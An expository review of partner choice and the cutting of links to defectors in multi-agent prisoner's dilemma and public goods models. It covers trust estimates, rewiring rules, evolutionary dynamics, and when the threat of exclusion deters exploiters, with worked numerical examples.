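# Cutting links with untrustworthy agents: partner choice and social isolation in multi-agent systems

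## How an agent comes to distrust a partner and cut the link

In multi-agent systems, partner choice is the freedom of agents to decide whom they deal with. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a firm, a trading program or a language model working on a task. Agents that meet repeatedly can exploit each other, and one that has been exploited may retaliate, appeal to whoever is in charge, or leave. If many agents separately leave the same exploiter, it ends up with nobody to deal with, even though nobody ordered this, so leaving can be a harsher response than it looks.

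Researchers usually represent the agents as a network, in which a link lets two agents interact. Rewiring means changing one's links by dropping, keeping or adding partners, and an agent's partner selection is the rule or learned policy by which it makes those choices. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, trace the idea through evolutionary models, experiments with people and learning algorithms. They call rewiring "a weak form of ostracism" because exploiters lose the chance to exploit the same partners repeatedly, while well-behaved agents keep their access to one another.

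### The games

The standard model of exploitation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives something up to benefit its partner, and a defector takes the benefit and gives up nothing. Two cooperators each get a payoff R, and two defectors each get P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. An agent then gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, because T > R and P > S, yet two defectors are worse off than two cooperators. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1.

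A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a single round. Repetition changes this, because an agent can respond to what its partner did last time. The best-known response is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that it became famous by winning political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. After one mistaken move, however, two Tit-for-Tat players can keep alternating between cooperation and defection, always out of step, with little chance of breaking the pattern, and neither leaves the partnership.

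An agent following Out-for-Tat leaves a partner that defected and stays with one that cooperated. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) gives Quit-for-Tat as another name for the rule and splits an agent's strategy into a game strategy (whether to cooperate or defect with each partner) and a networking strategy (whom to approach and which links to keep). Tit-for-Tat is a game strategy, whereas Out-for-Tat is a networking strategy and doesn't determine whether the agent itself cooperates. A defector can therefore follow it too, leaving other defectors to look for more cooperative partners. If both partners follow the rule, they stay together only as long as both cooperate, which is how Russell and colleagues define it.

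The public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. Each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Suppose five members hold 10 tokens each and the pot triples. If all of them contribute everything, each ends with 30. If one contributes nothing, each member receives 24, and the free rider, which kept its 10, ends with 34. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) observes that the conflict disappears once the factor exceeds the number of players, because each player then gets back more than it contributes. The paper also notes that leaving a pair ends the game, whereas a larger group still has a pot after one member leaves, so the modeller has to decide how its benefits work from then on. A contributor in a group of five also cannot drop the free rider without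 dropping the other three contributors, so cutting links is easier to study in the pairwise game.

On a network, each agent plays with its neighbours, the agents it has links to, and adds up what it earns. The shape of the network may matter less than one would expect. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five layouts, from separate cliques to a random network. They found that the layout, which players could not change, had no significant effect on average contributions.

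### From a bad move to a cut link

Usually, both agents must agree to form a link, but either can break it alone. In *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, the economist Matthew Jackson (2001) treats mutual consent as the common case, as in friendships, alliances and trade, and contrasts it with a link to a website, which one side can create alone. This rule favours wary agents because an exploiter cannot keep a partner that wants to leave or force a new one to accept a link.

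Within that rule, each agent goes through a cycle. It starts with observation: the agent plays a round and sees what its partner did. Then it updates a trust estimate, its running guess at how likely this partner is to cooperate. A simple version is

trust = (1 + cooperations seen) / (2 + moves seen).

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), designed for online trade, estimates the probability that a partner will cooperate as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r is the number of past cooperations and s the number of defections. It assumes that the partner has a fixed but unknown probability p of cooperating, and that every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence. Given the partner's record, p has a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the estimate is its mean. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, a partner with seven cooperations and one defection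 gets 0.8, and one that has cooperated once in five moves gets 2/7, or about 0.29. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single observation, as the raw share of cooperative moves would. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, scores its members with this formula. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) includes a similar scheme for teams that solve tasks together, which starts trust at 0.5 and adjusts it by whether a peer's answers were right.

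Next the agent compares the estimate with a threshold, such as 0.5. The estimate falls below 0.5 exactly when the partner has defected more often than it has cooperated, so the agent cuts its link to a partner at 0.29. This threshold makes sense if the agent can find a replacement, because a stranger's estimate is 0.5 and a partner below that is a worse bet. It would be too strict if the alternative were no partner at all. An agent that cooperates expects 3p − (1 − p) from each round on the link, which is positive for any p above 0.25, so a partner at 0.29 is still slightly better than none. The payoffs matter as well. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* describes an experiment with T = 60, R = 30, P = 0 and S = −30. With those payoffs the break-even value of p is 0.5, so a cooperating agent would lose points on average by keeping a link to a partner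 at 0.29.

The comparison can lead the agent to cut partners it should have kept when it has little evidence, and to react slowly when it has a lot. One defection by a stranger lowers the estimate to 1/3, but under the starting assumption there is still a 25 percent chance that this partner cooperates more often than not. After one cooperation in five moves, the chance is about 11 percent. If a partner cooperates seven times and then starts defecting every time, the estimate doesn't fall below 0.5 until the eighth defection.

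Jøsang and Ismail make the agent respond faster by giving old evidence less weight. Before each new observation, the agent multiplies its earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, the turncoat drops below the threshold on its third defection instead of its eighth. With a factor of 0, only the last move counts, and the rule becomes Out-for-Tat. Forgetting also makes hasty cuts more likely, so how much an agent should forget depends on how often partners really change.

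The agent then either keeps the link or cuts it. After a cut, it sees no new moves by the former partner that could restore its trust.

The agent then has to find a replacement, which can be the hardest part. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early multi-agent model, either player may split the pair, but the unpaired players have to wait for the next round of random matching. The paper concludes that leaving can still be a rational response to a defection, because the search may turn up a cooperator, and a known cooperator is worth more than an unknown opponent. *Core-Periphery Segregation* adds that where cooperators are scarce, a searching agent mostly meets more defectors and may do better to settle for a few mediocre links.

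*Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that varied the price of information about potential partners. Participants started with four partners each and played 15 periods of the prisoner's dilemma. In every period they chose a move, then either cut one link, asked for a random new partner or did nothing. Before accepting or refusing a candidate, they could pay to learn the candidate's last move. Cutting was free and needed nobody's agreement. Participants saw how many of their neighbours had defected but got no record of each one, so they could cut "one who defected" but could not single out a neighbour for an older betrayal. When checking a candidate was free, cooperators did it 95 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of participants were cooperating in the last period. At the highest price, which was still less than the gain from one round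 with a cooperator, cooperators checked about 60 percent of the time and final cooperation was about 35 percent. Cutting was equally easy in both conditions, but at the highest price people knew less about the partners they were accepting.

### Five agents, one defector

In an example network of five agents, all linked to one another, four always cooperate and one always defects. Each cooperator earns 3 from each of the other three cooperators and loses 1 against the defector, or 8 in total per round. The defector earns 5 from each of its four partners, or 20 in total. After one round, each cooperator's trust estimate for the defector is 1/3. If all four apply the 0.5 threshold, they all cut their links to the defector.

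| Situation | Each cooperator | The fifth agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 8 | 20 | 52 |
| All four cut the defector | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| The fifth agent cooperates instead | 12 | 12 | 60 |

Cutting the links protects the cooperators, who are each better off by 1 because defectors exploit them less. It also sorts the agents, so that cooperators are now linked only to other cooperators. Six of the ten original links joined two cooperators, and those six are the ones that remain. Sorting can be mistaken for moral improvement by anyone who only counts moves. Cooperative moves rise from 16 of 20 per round (80 percent) to 12 of 12 (100 percent), even though every agent behaves exactly as before.

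Deterrence and reform require a change of behaviour. If the fifth agent foresees the cut, it can compare defecting, which brings 20 once and then nothing, with cooperating, which brings 12 every round and is ahead by the second, 24 to 20. If it cooperates for that reason, the threat has deterred it. If it defects, loses its partners, then starts cooperating and finds agents willing to take it back, it has reformed. Both routes can lead to the bottom row of the table, so they can be distinguished only by looking at the agent's history.

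Protection alone lowered the group's total payoff from 52 to 36, because the cooperators cut four links with the defector and each had been adding T + S = 4. The result depends on the payoffs used. If S were −6, each exploited cooperator would lose more than the defector gained, and the same four cuts would raise the total from 32 to 36. A total that counts the exploiter's gains in full may also be the wrong measure. But the cooperators' gain is not enough to show that cutting off defectors is good for the population. That claim needs either a payoff structure in which exploitation is wasteful or evidence that behaviour changes.

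Jackson's theory explains why the agents end up with the smaller total. He calls a network pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting one of its links and no missing link would benefit one of the two agents without hurting the other. The full network is not stable, because every cooperator gains 1 by cutting the defector. The network without the defector is stable, because the defector would gain from rejoining but any cooperator that linked to it would lose. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, by Jackson and Wolinsky, had already shown that self-interested agents need not settle into the network with the highest total. If the defector paid each cooperator 2 per round, the cooperators would have 10 each and the defector 12, and all five would prefer that to the cut, but the game doesn't allow such payments.

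### Ostracism, isolation and the alternatives

Ostracism is the policy of linking to cooperators and cutting links with defectors, while isolation is the state of having few or no links. If only two of the four cooperators had cut their links to the defector, there would have been ostracism without complete isolation, and the defector would still be earning 10 a round, more than anyone else. A newcomer whom nobody has met yet is isolated without having been ostracised. Partial exclusion seems to be more common than complete isolation. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a review of models of opinion and influence, reports that networks whose links can change tend to develop a core of cooperators with defectors at the edge. In the free-information condition of *Know Thy Neighbor*, the few remaining defectors were poorly connected, but not all of them were completely cut off.

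Punishment, in the usual game-theoretic sense, lowers the punisher's own payoff. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone would like someone else to do the punishing. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports simulations of earlier schemes in which punishers lose a fixed amount of payoff, and cooperators who left the punishing to others took over almost the whole population. In the five-agent example, an agent gains 1 by cutting a link, so this problem does not arise. It would arise if S were above zero, or if searching for a replacement reduced the agent's payoff more than the bad partner did.

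An agent can instead keep the link and answer defection with defection, as in Tit-for-Tat. With only two players, this punishes only the defector. On a network it may also punish others, because agents in many models make a single choice that applies to all their neighbours, as *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* notes. If one of the four cooperators retaliates this way, the defector loses 5, the same amount it would lose if the link were cut. But the three bystanders drop from 8 to 4 each, and their own trust estimates now give them grounds to leave the retaliator.

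A central authority can also isolate a defector, but it does so through a single decision that removes all of the agent's links. Agents that share a record still each decide about their own links, although a shared record is easy to confuse with a shared decision. Jøsang and Ismail describe marketplaces such as eBay, where a central server stores everyone's ratings, and systems in which each participant keeps its own ratings and asks others for theirs. In their scheme, agents can pool evidence by adding their counts. An agent that has seen three cooperations in four moves trusts the partner at 0.67. If it adds a neighbour's record of one in five, its estimate falls to 5/11, about 0.45, and it cuts a partner that had treated it rather well. Pooling makes exclusion faster and more complete, but it spreads mistakes and lies just as efficiently.

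This kind of exclusion is "emergent" because it results from many separate decisions that nobody ordered. Each of the four cooperators had a rule about a single link, with no rule about isolating anyone, and the four rules happened to apply to the same agent. Designers usually fix such rules in advance, according to *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), though agents can also learn them from experience.

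## Evolutionary models in which links change with behaviour

In the five-agent example, only the links changed. Evolutionary models let behaviour change too. Each agent follows one strategy at a time, such as always cooperating or always defecting. Every so often the model compares two agents, and one may adopt the other's strategy. This is more likely if the other has earned more. The step can represent imitation, or reproduction in which the offspring of successful agents replace unsuccessful ones. The agents don't work out which strategy would benefit them or choose how to treat their links. The modeller sets the rewiring rule in advance and then observes which strategy spreads.

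Many of these models use the same copying formula. If agent A has earned f_A and agent B has earned f_B, B takes over A's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))).

β sets how strongly earnings affect copying. At β = 0, B copies A half the time, whatever they earn, and at a very high β the lower earner almost always copies the higher one. With β = 0.1, B copies A 73 percent of the time if A is 10 points ahead and 27 percent of the time if A is 10 points behind. A slightly worse strategy can therefore spread by luck, especially in a small population.

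### When links change much faster than strategies

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, found a way to take the network out of the calculation. Their agents have no trust estimates. Links form and break at average rates that depend only on the types of the two agents. An unlinked pair of types i and j forms a link at rate α_i α_j, where each α measures how eagerly that type seeks partners, and a linked pair breaks up at rate γ_ij. If there are N_ij such pairs and X_ij of them currently have a link, then

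dX_ij/dt = α_i α_j (N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij.

The first term counts new links among the pairs without one, and the second counts the links that break. The number of links settles where the two terms are equal, which is where the linked share of pairs is

φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij).

This is also the share of time that any one pair of that kind spends linked. Suppose that links settle long before anyone changes strategy. A cooperator earns R from another cooperator only while they are linked, so on average it earns φ_CC × R. The other payoffs likewise become φ_CD × S, φ_CD × T and φ_DD × P. Strategies then spread as they would if everyone were linked to everyone else and played a game with these payoffs.

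This case uses the payoffs from the five-agent example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1. Both types seek partners equally eagerly, with α = 0.6, so links of every kind form at rate 0.36 and differ only in the rate at which they break.

| Agent | Partner | Breaking rate | Share of time linked | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 0.04 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
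| Cooperator | Defector | 0.54 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 0.54 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Defector | Defector | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A link between two cooperators lasts 25 units of time on average, and a link between a cooperator and a defector lasts less than 2. In the original game, defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating, 5 compared with 3. In the new game it yields a lower one, 2.0 compared with 2.7. Defecting against a defector is still better than cooperating, 0 compared with −0.4. The best response to each strategy is now the same strategy, so the new game is a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

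Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a large population. Averaged over all possible partners, a cooperator earns 2.7x − 0.4(1 − x) = 3.1x − 0.4, and a defector earns 2x. Cooperators earn more, and cooperation spreads, when x exceeds 0.4/1.1, or about 36 percent. At 50 percent, cooperators earn 1.15 and defectors earn 1.0, and copying tends to carry the population to full cooperation. At 20 percent, cooperators earn 0.22 and defectors earn 0.40, so cooperators tend to die out.

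If all three shares are equal, every payoff shrinks by the same factor φ, and a cooperator earns φ(1 + x) less than a defector at every value of x, so defection always wins. Changing partners often therefore doesn't help cooperators unless bad links break faster than good ones. Random changes can even harm cooperation. In *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, Antonioni and Tomassini (2011) added them to a kind of network that supports cooperation when its links are fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation vanished once links changed at random as often as agents revised their strategies.

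The game becomes a coordination game only if φ_CC × R exceeds φ_CD × T. With these payoffs, a mixed pair must spend less than 60 percent as much time linked as a pair of cooperators, and in the example it spends 44 percent. The share of cooperators needed for cooperation to start spreading rises quickly with the mixed share, from about 11 percent of the population at 0.2 to 71 percent at 0.5, and at 0.54 cooperators lose their advantage. This threshold stays above zero as long as mixed links exist, because a lone cooperator among defectors always earns less than they do. The model therefore explains how cooperation takes over from a sizeable minority, but not how that minority arose.

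Pacheco and colleagues also considered agents that judge a link only by how productive it is. In their version a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, so that R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The condition for a coordination game is then r > c/b, where r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC measures how much less often mixed pairs are linked. If a mixed link lasts 1/p as long as a link between two cooperators, then

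r = (p − 1) / (p + θ),

where θ is the linking rate α² multiplied by the lifetime of a link between cooperators. Suppose mixed links last half as long, so p = 2. If θ is close to zero, r is close to 1/2, and cooperation can spread when b is more than twice c. If θ is 4, r falls to 1/6, and b has to be more than six times c. Agents that are quick to form links with anyone soon replace the bad links they have dropped, so they have to drop them much sooner to get the same protection.

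### Redirecting a link away from a defector

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) simulates each agent's decisions about individual links instead of using averages. An agent is satisfied with a link if its partner cooperates and dissatisfied if its partner defects, whatever it does itself. If both agents are satisfied, nothing happens. If only A is dissatisfied with its link to B, A tries to redirect the link to a randomly chosen neighbour of B. The copying formula gives the probability that A succeeds, which rises with A's earnings relative to B's. If both are dissatisfied, the link always moves, and the same formula gives each agent's probability of keeping it.

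A's new partner is one of B's neighbours, even though B is a defector. A has only local information, and defectors also look for cooperators, so B's neighbours should be a fairly good place to find one. Contrary to the usual assumptions about links, A may fail to leave B, and the new partner cannot refuse A.

The simulations had 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, with an average of 10, 20, 30 or 40 links each. In the hardest game, R = 1, P = 0, T = 2 and S = −1, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 30. At the simulations' β of 0.005, the cooperator gets away from the defector 46 percent of the time. Exploited cooperators are therefore slightly less likely to win these contests than the defectors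 exploiting them.

The updating rate W is the average number of link updates per strategy update. Each step of the simulation is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a link update otherwise. At W = 0 the network never changes, and at W = 4 on average four out of five steps are link updates. In a strategy update, a random agent compares its earnings with those of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy.

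Santos and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. In the hardest game, cooperators died out when W was small but replaced all the defectors when W exceeded a critical value, about 4 for agents with 30 links. They cite an earlier result that cooperation on fixed networks with weak selection needs b/c to exceed the average number of links. With 30 links, the benefit would have to be more than 30 times the cost, whereas in their model twice the cost was enough. The critical value of W rises with the number of links, because agents have more links to redirect, and with β, because a higher β gives more weight to defectors' higher earnings.

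A network of 1,000 agents with 30 links each has 15,000 links. At the critical rate of 4, about 4,000 link updates take place by the time each agent has had one chance on average to revise its strategy, enough to consider only about a quarter of the links. Cooperators can win even though they leave most of their bad links alone in that time.

Cooperators also win without isolating anyone. The simulation keeps the total number of links constant and doesn't let an agent lose its last one, so every defector has at least one partner. Close to the critical rate, the network becomes very unequal because the few surviving cooperators attract so many links that they become hubs. Well above that rate, more cooperators compete for the redirected links and the inequality declines.

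### How the updating rate matters

*Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review of models in which strategies and networks change together, singles out the dependence on time scales as an important finding of this work. Pacheco and colleagues had exact results only for the two extremes. If links change much faster than strategies, the new payoffs apply. If links change much more slowly, the agents in effect play on the network they started with, and on a complete network defection wins. To see what happens in between, they simulated 100 agents, half of them cooperators, 100 times for each ratio of the two speeds. One or the other extreme described the outcome well except within a band where the ratio varied by a factor of ten. (The paper's text and its figure caption place that band on opposite sides of equal speed, so its width is more reliable than its location.)

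Neither model supports a universal rule for how many link updates an agent needs per strategy update. The two papers count updates differently, and the critical rate depends on the payoffs, the number of links and β. Other researchers have reported that cooperation does best at an intermediate rate rather than above a threshold. In *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) try to explain the disagreement with a framework that can combine different rules for links and for copying. It includes the link equations of Pacheco and colleagues as a special case.

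In one set of their simulations, 20 agents, 15 of them initially cooperators, linked to any cooperator they came across, dropped any defector, and copied a neighbour that had earned more. On most starting networks, almost everyone ended up defecting when links changed less than ten times as fast as strategies, while some cooperation survived at higher ratios. This apparent threshold is partly due to the simulations stopping after a fixed number of steps. At a ratio of ten, only about half of the possible strategy updates had happened by the end, so defection had not had time to reach everyone. Cooperation that survives in a simulation of this kind is therefore weaker evidence than in those of Santos and colleagues, which ran until one strategy had taken over or 10^8 generations had passed.

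Bara and colleagues also ran some simulations that started with the 15 cooperators all linked to one another and the five defectors linked to nobody. Under the same rules, cooperation was lowest at intermediate ratios. When links changed slowly, defectors joined the cooperators a few at a time, and most copied them before more defectors arrived. When links changed somewhat faster, defectors joined more quickly than the cooperators could convert them. When links changed faster still, the simulation again ended before many agents had switched. Faster link updating can therefore help defectors get in as well as help cooperators get away, and which effect is stronger depends on who is linked to whom at the start.

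### Why the spread of cooperation is not reform

Suppose the population from the worked example has 90 cooperators and 10 defectors. At any moment, a cooperator has links to about 80 other cooperators and 4 defectors. A defector has about 40 links in total, so it is shunned but not isolated. In a complete network, where everybody is linked to everybody else, each cooperator would face all 10 defectors, so rewiring protects cooperators. It also raises the share of a cooperator's links that lead to other cooperators, from 90 percent in a complete network to 95 percent.

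In these models, the share of cooperators can rise to 100 percent because agents copy others that earned more, and exclusion lowers what defectors earn. This shows neither deterrence nor reform. Defectors don't link their lower earnings to their defection, so the prospect of losing more never stops them from defecting. An agent that switches to cooperation is only copying a higher earner. If the copying step stands for reproduction, no agent has switched at all, because the new cooperator is a different individual from the former defector.

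Complete isolation can prevent an agent from changing. Under the rule of Santos and colleagues, agents copy only their neighbours, so an agent without links would have nobody to copy. In the simulations of Bara and colleagues that began with five unlinked defectors, no agent changed strategy until a defector had obtained a link to a cooperator. The defectors that came to cooperate did so after linking to cooperators, which they could do without the cooperators' consent. Pacheco and colleagues avoid this problem by letting any two agents compare earnings, linked or not, which assumes that an isolated agent can still see everyone else's earnings. Testing whether an agent would change in response to its own losses requires a model without copying. Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025) replaced copying with learning in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*.

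### When a defector can always find someone new

A defector in the model of Pacheco and colleagues spends much of its time without links to potential victims. Losing a partner would hurt it less if it could find a new one immediately, as in the model that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*. Each agent has one partner at a time, and everyone, including the defectors, follows Out-for-Tat, so a pair with a defector in it splits after one round. A pair of cooperators splits only by chance, with probability ρ after each round. All the single agents then form new pairs at random before the next round.

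If cooperation costs c and gives the partner b, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction of cooperators x satisfies

x(1 − x) = ρbc / ((1 − ρ)(b − c)²).

The left side can't exceed 1/4, so two such points exist only if ρ < (b − c)²/(b + c)². *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* states the same condition in terms of time. Two cooperators must expect to stay together for more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds, which is 4 rounds when b = 3 and c = 1.

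With those payoffs and ρ = 1/6, two cooperators stay together for 6 rounds on average, and the two points are at about 18 and 82 percent. If fewer than 18 percent of the agents cooperate at the start, cooperation dies out. If more do, the population moves to 82 percent and stays there. It doesn't reach full cooperation because a single defector among cooperators would find a new cooperator every round and earn 3 each time, while the cooperators earned 2. As defectors become more common, they meet each other more often. They return to the pool of single agents after every round, whereas cooperators tend to stay with their partners, so at the stable point only about 54 percent of the agents looking for a partner cooperate, compared with 82 percent of the whole population. Both strategies then earn about 1.6 per round.

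Comparing the two models suggests that how easily a defector finds new partners after a link is cut matters as much as the cut itself. In the worked example from Pacheco and colleagues, a lone defector has links to only 40 percent of the cooperators, so it earns less than they do and full cooperation is stable. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a defector plays every round, and only the presence of other defectors limits its earnings. In both models, leaving protects cooperators and helps pair them with each other, but it drives defectors out only where finding a new partner is slow or uncertain.

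Zhang and colleagues compared their prediction with the behaviour of 264 students in Beijing, who played for money under three sets of rules. Students who met a new partner every round cooperated 32 percent of the time. Those who could leave their partners cooperated 56 percent of the time, with little change over 60 rounds. Those who had to stay with the same partner, and so had to face retaliation if they defected, cooperated most, at 72 percent. Their pairs ended at random, with probability 1/6 per round.

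The model had predicted 82 percent where students could leave. The gap arose partly because the students didn't follow the assumed rule very strictly. They chose to stay with a defecting partner 53 percent of the time, and some answered defection with defection, as in Tit-for-Tat. The steady 56 percent is consistent with a mixed population at a stable point but doesn't confirm the mechanism, because the experiment didn't test whether the students got there by copying whoever earned more.

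Stability may also depend on how many strategies the modeller allows. In *Opting out*, agents differ only in whether they cooperate, and all of them leave defectors. In the simulations in *Repeated games with partner choice*, mutation can produce new strategies for the whole repeated game. Cooperation in these simulations tends to break down completely and then return, whether or not agents can leave. Populations spend more time cooperating when agents can leave, partly because they escape universal defection sooner. But an agent that can leave is also harder to punish by defecting against it.

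### When cooperation is a matter of degree

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) gives each agent a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, whereas agents in the models so far either cooperated or defected. The strength of a link represents how often two agents interact, and it quickly settles at the average of their levels. It is therefore 1 for two full cooperators, 0.5 for a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 for two full defectors. Agents gradually move towards the levels of their neighbours, and more strongly towards those of neighbours that earn more. The paper uses a mean-field analysis, which follows the distribution of levels in a very large population instead of each agent separately.

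If the population starts with only full cooperators and full defectors, the formula of Pacheco and colleagues applies at the outset. With shares of 1 and 0.5, cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up c/(b − c) of the population. The 2026 paper has the same fraction as its minimum share of initial cooperators. But its guarantee that average cooperation won't fall also requires b ≥ 3c, which is stricter than the b > 2c implied by the Pacheco formula.

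The stricter requirement arises once the agents have become similar. Suppose everyone cooperates at level m, so every link has strength m, and one agent raises its level slightly. Its links become stronger, and each is worth (b − c)m. But the agent also loses c for each unit of added cooperation, multiplied by the link's strength m. It gains only if (b − c)m > 2cm, which means b > 3c. When b is less than 3c, slightly less cooperative agents earn more than the rest, and the others become less cooperative too.

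Without random variation, the population converges on a single level of cooperation, which can't be higher than the highest level present at the start. Even when earnings have no effect, an evenly split population ends at about 0.61 instead of 0.5, because agents interact more with cooperative neighbours and so move towards them more. The final level approaches 1 as β increases if earnings matter, b > 3c, and the initial shares lie within the range the proof requires.

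Random variation lets agents try levels that nobody has used before. In the paper's numerical calculations with a little noise, the population first bunches together and then drifts towards cooperation. When b is at least 3c, most agents end up near 0.8, while on a complete network with fixed links they end up near 0. The formal proof that a stable distribution exists assumes a noise variance over 400 times the one used in these calculations, so the cooperative outcome at realistic noise levels rests on numerical evidence.

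This model comes closer to describing rehabilitation than the earlier ones. A defector can become more cooperative in small steps, and each step immediately strengthens its links. However, the defector is still copying others, and its links recover because the modeller has assumed that agents don't hold past defection against each other.

### When the linking habits themselves evolve

All these models take the rewiring rule as given. In *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, Akçay (2018) asked what happens if agents inherit their linking habits, which then evolve along with cooperation. In his simulations, a newborn agent links to its parent, to each of its parent's contacts with one probability, and to each remaining member of the group with another. Each cooperator pays a fixed cost and provides a fixed total benefit, which its contacts share equally. When the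 linking probabilities are fixed, cooperation survives as long as agents form few random links, because cooperators then interact mostly with other cooperators.

When the probabilities could evolve, cooperation spread quickly and then collapsed. In a cooperative population, almost any contact is worth having, so agents that link to everyone do best and random linking increases. This makes the groups more mixed, so defectors find more cooperators to exploit and defection takes over.

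Imposing a cost on each link can prevent the collapse, because it lowers the payoff from linking indiscriminately. But the cost may cancel the gains from cooperation. In some of Akçay's simulations, the more cooperative population had a lower average fitness than the less cooperative one. At moderate or high link costs, larger benefits from cooperating could also undermine cooperation, since they made random links more rewarding. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator bears a separate cost to benefit each contact, link costs did not rescue cooperation.

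Agents in Akçay's model don't drop partners for defecting, so his result doesn't refute the work on partner choice, but he conjectures that partner choice would run into the same problem. Pacheco, Santos and their colleagues fix how quickly each type leaves defectors. If that speed could evolve, selectiveness could fade once nearly everyone cooperates, because an agent then gains little from it, and the population would be open to the next defector. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, had already let agents' willingness to cut bad links evolve, and they found an arms race between cooperators and defectors in how quickly they adjust their ties. Their result is compatible with Akçay's conjecture, because the arms race continues only while there are defectors. Earlier models of pairs, which Akçay cites, suggest that agents remain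 choosy only if mutation or immigration keeps supplying partners worth avoiding.

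## When the threat of exclusion works, and when it misfires

Agents in evolutionary models copy whoever earned more and don't look ahead. An agent that does look ahead may cooperate because it expects its partner to leave if it defects. Suppose its only partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then leaves for good. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to this one. This weight can represent patience or the probability that there is a next round. If the game continues with probability 0.8 after each round, then d = 0.8 and the game lasts five rounds on average.

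An agent that always cooperates earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. If it defects now, it earns T once and then V in each later round, where V is whatever an excluded agent can still earn. That is worth T + dV/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

T − R ≤ (d/(1 − d)) × (R − V).

The left side is the one-off gain from defecting, and the right side is the loss in all later rounds. With T = 5 and R = 3, the gain is 2. If exclusion means earning nothing, the agent loses 3 per round, and d must be at least 0.4. If it can earn 2.5 elsewhere, it loses only 0.5 per round, and d must be at least 0.8. If it can earn 3 or more elsewhere, exclusion won't deter it, however patient it is. The same threat can therefore deter one exploiter but not another, depending on their other options.

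The number of partners that leave also matters. Suppose an agent has four cooperating partners and cheats only one of them. If only the victim leaves, d must be at least 0.4, as before. If all four leave, the agent loses 12 per round for a gain of 2, and a d of about 0.14 is enough. Exclusion is a much stronger deterrent when unharmed partners also leave, but they have to find out about the defection from someone.

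A victim must also prefer leaving to staying. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players end their association and live alone, and found that this option makes cooperation more likely to evolve if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. The deterrence condition suggests why, since an exploiter has little to lose if that payoff is high, and a victim does better by staying and defecting in return if it is below P, so its threat to leave isn't believable. A believable threat gives a cooperative player more power over its partner. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a non-cooperative player can force its opponent to stop cooperating if neither can leave, but a cooperative player that can leave can force its opponent to cooperate.

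### Exploiters that can start again

An exploiter that finds a new cooperator after every defection earns T in every round, so V = T and nothing deters it. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study pairs in which either player can leave at any time for a new partner that knows nothing about its past. Cooperation can survive if every new partnership begins with an unprofitable phase, which the paper calls hazing. With the payoffs above, suppose that all new pairs defect in their first round and cooperate from then on. An agent that cheats in the second round and moves on earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, or 2.5 per round. An agent that stays earns 3 in every round except the first. Staying is better if d is at least 2/3. (That is less than 0.8 because the cheater's next partnership starts with the round that pays nothing.)

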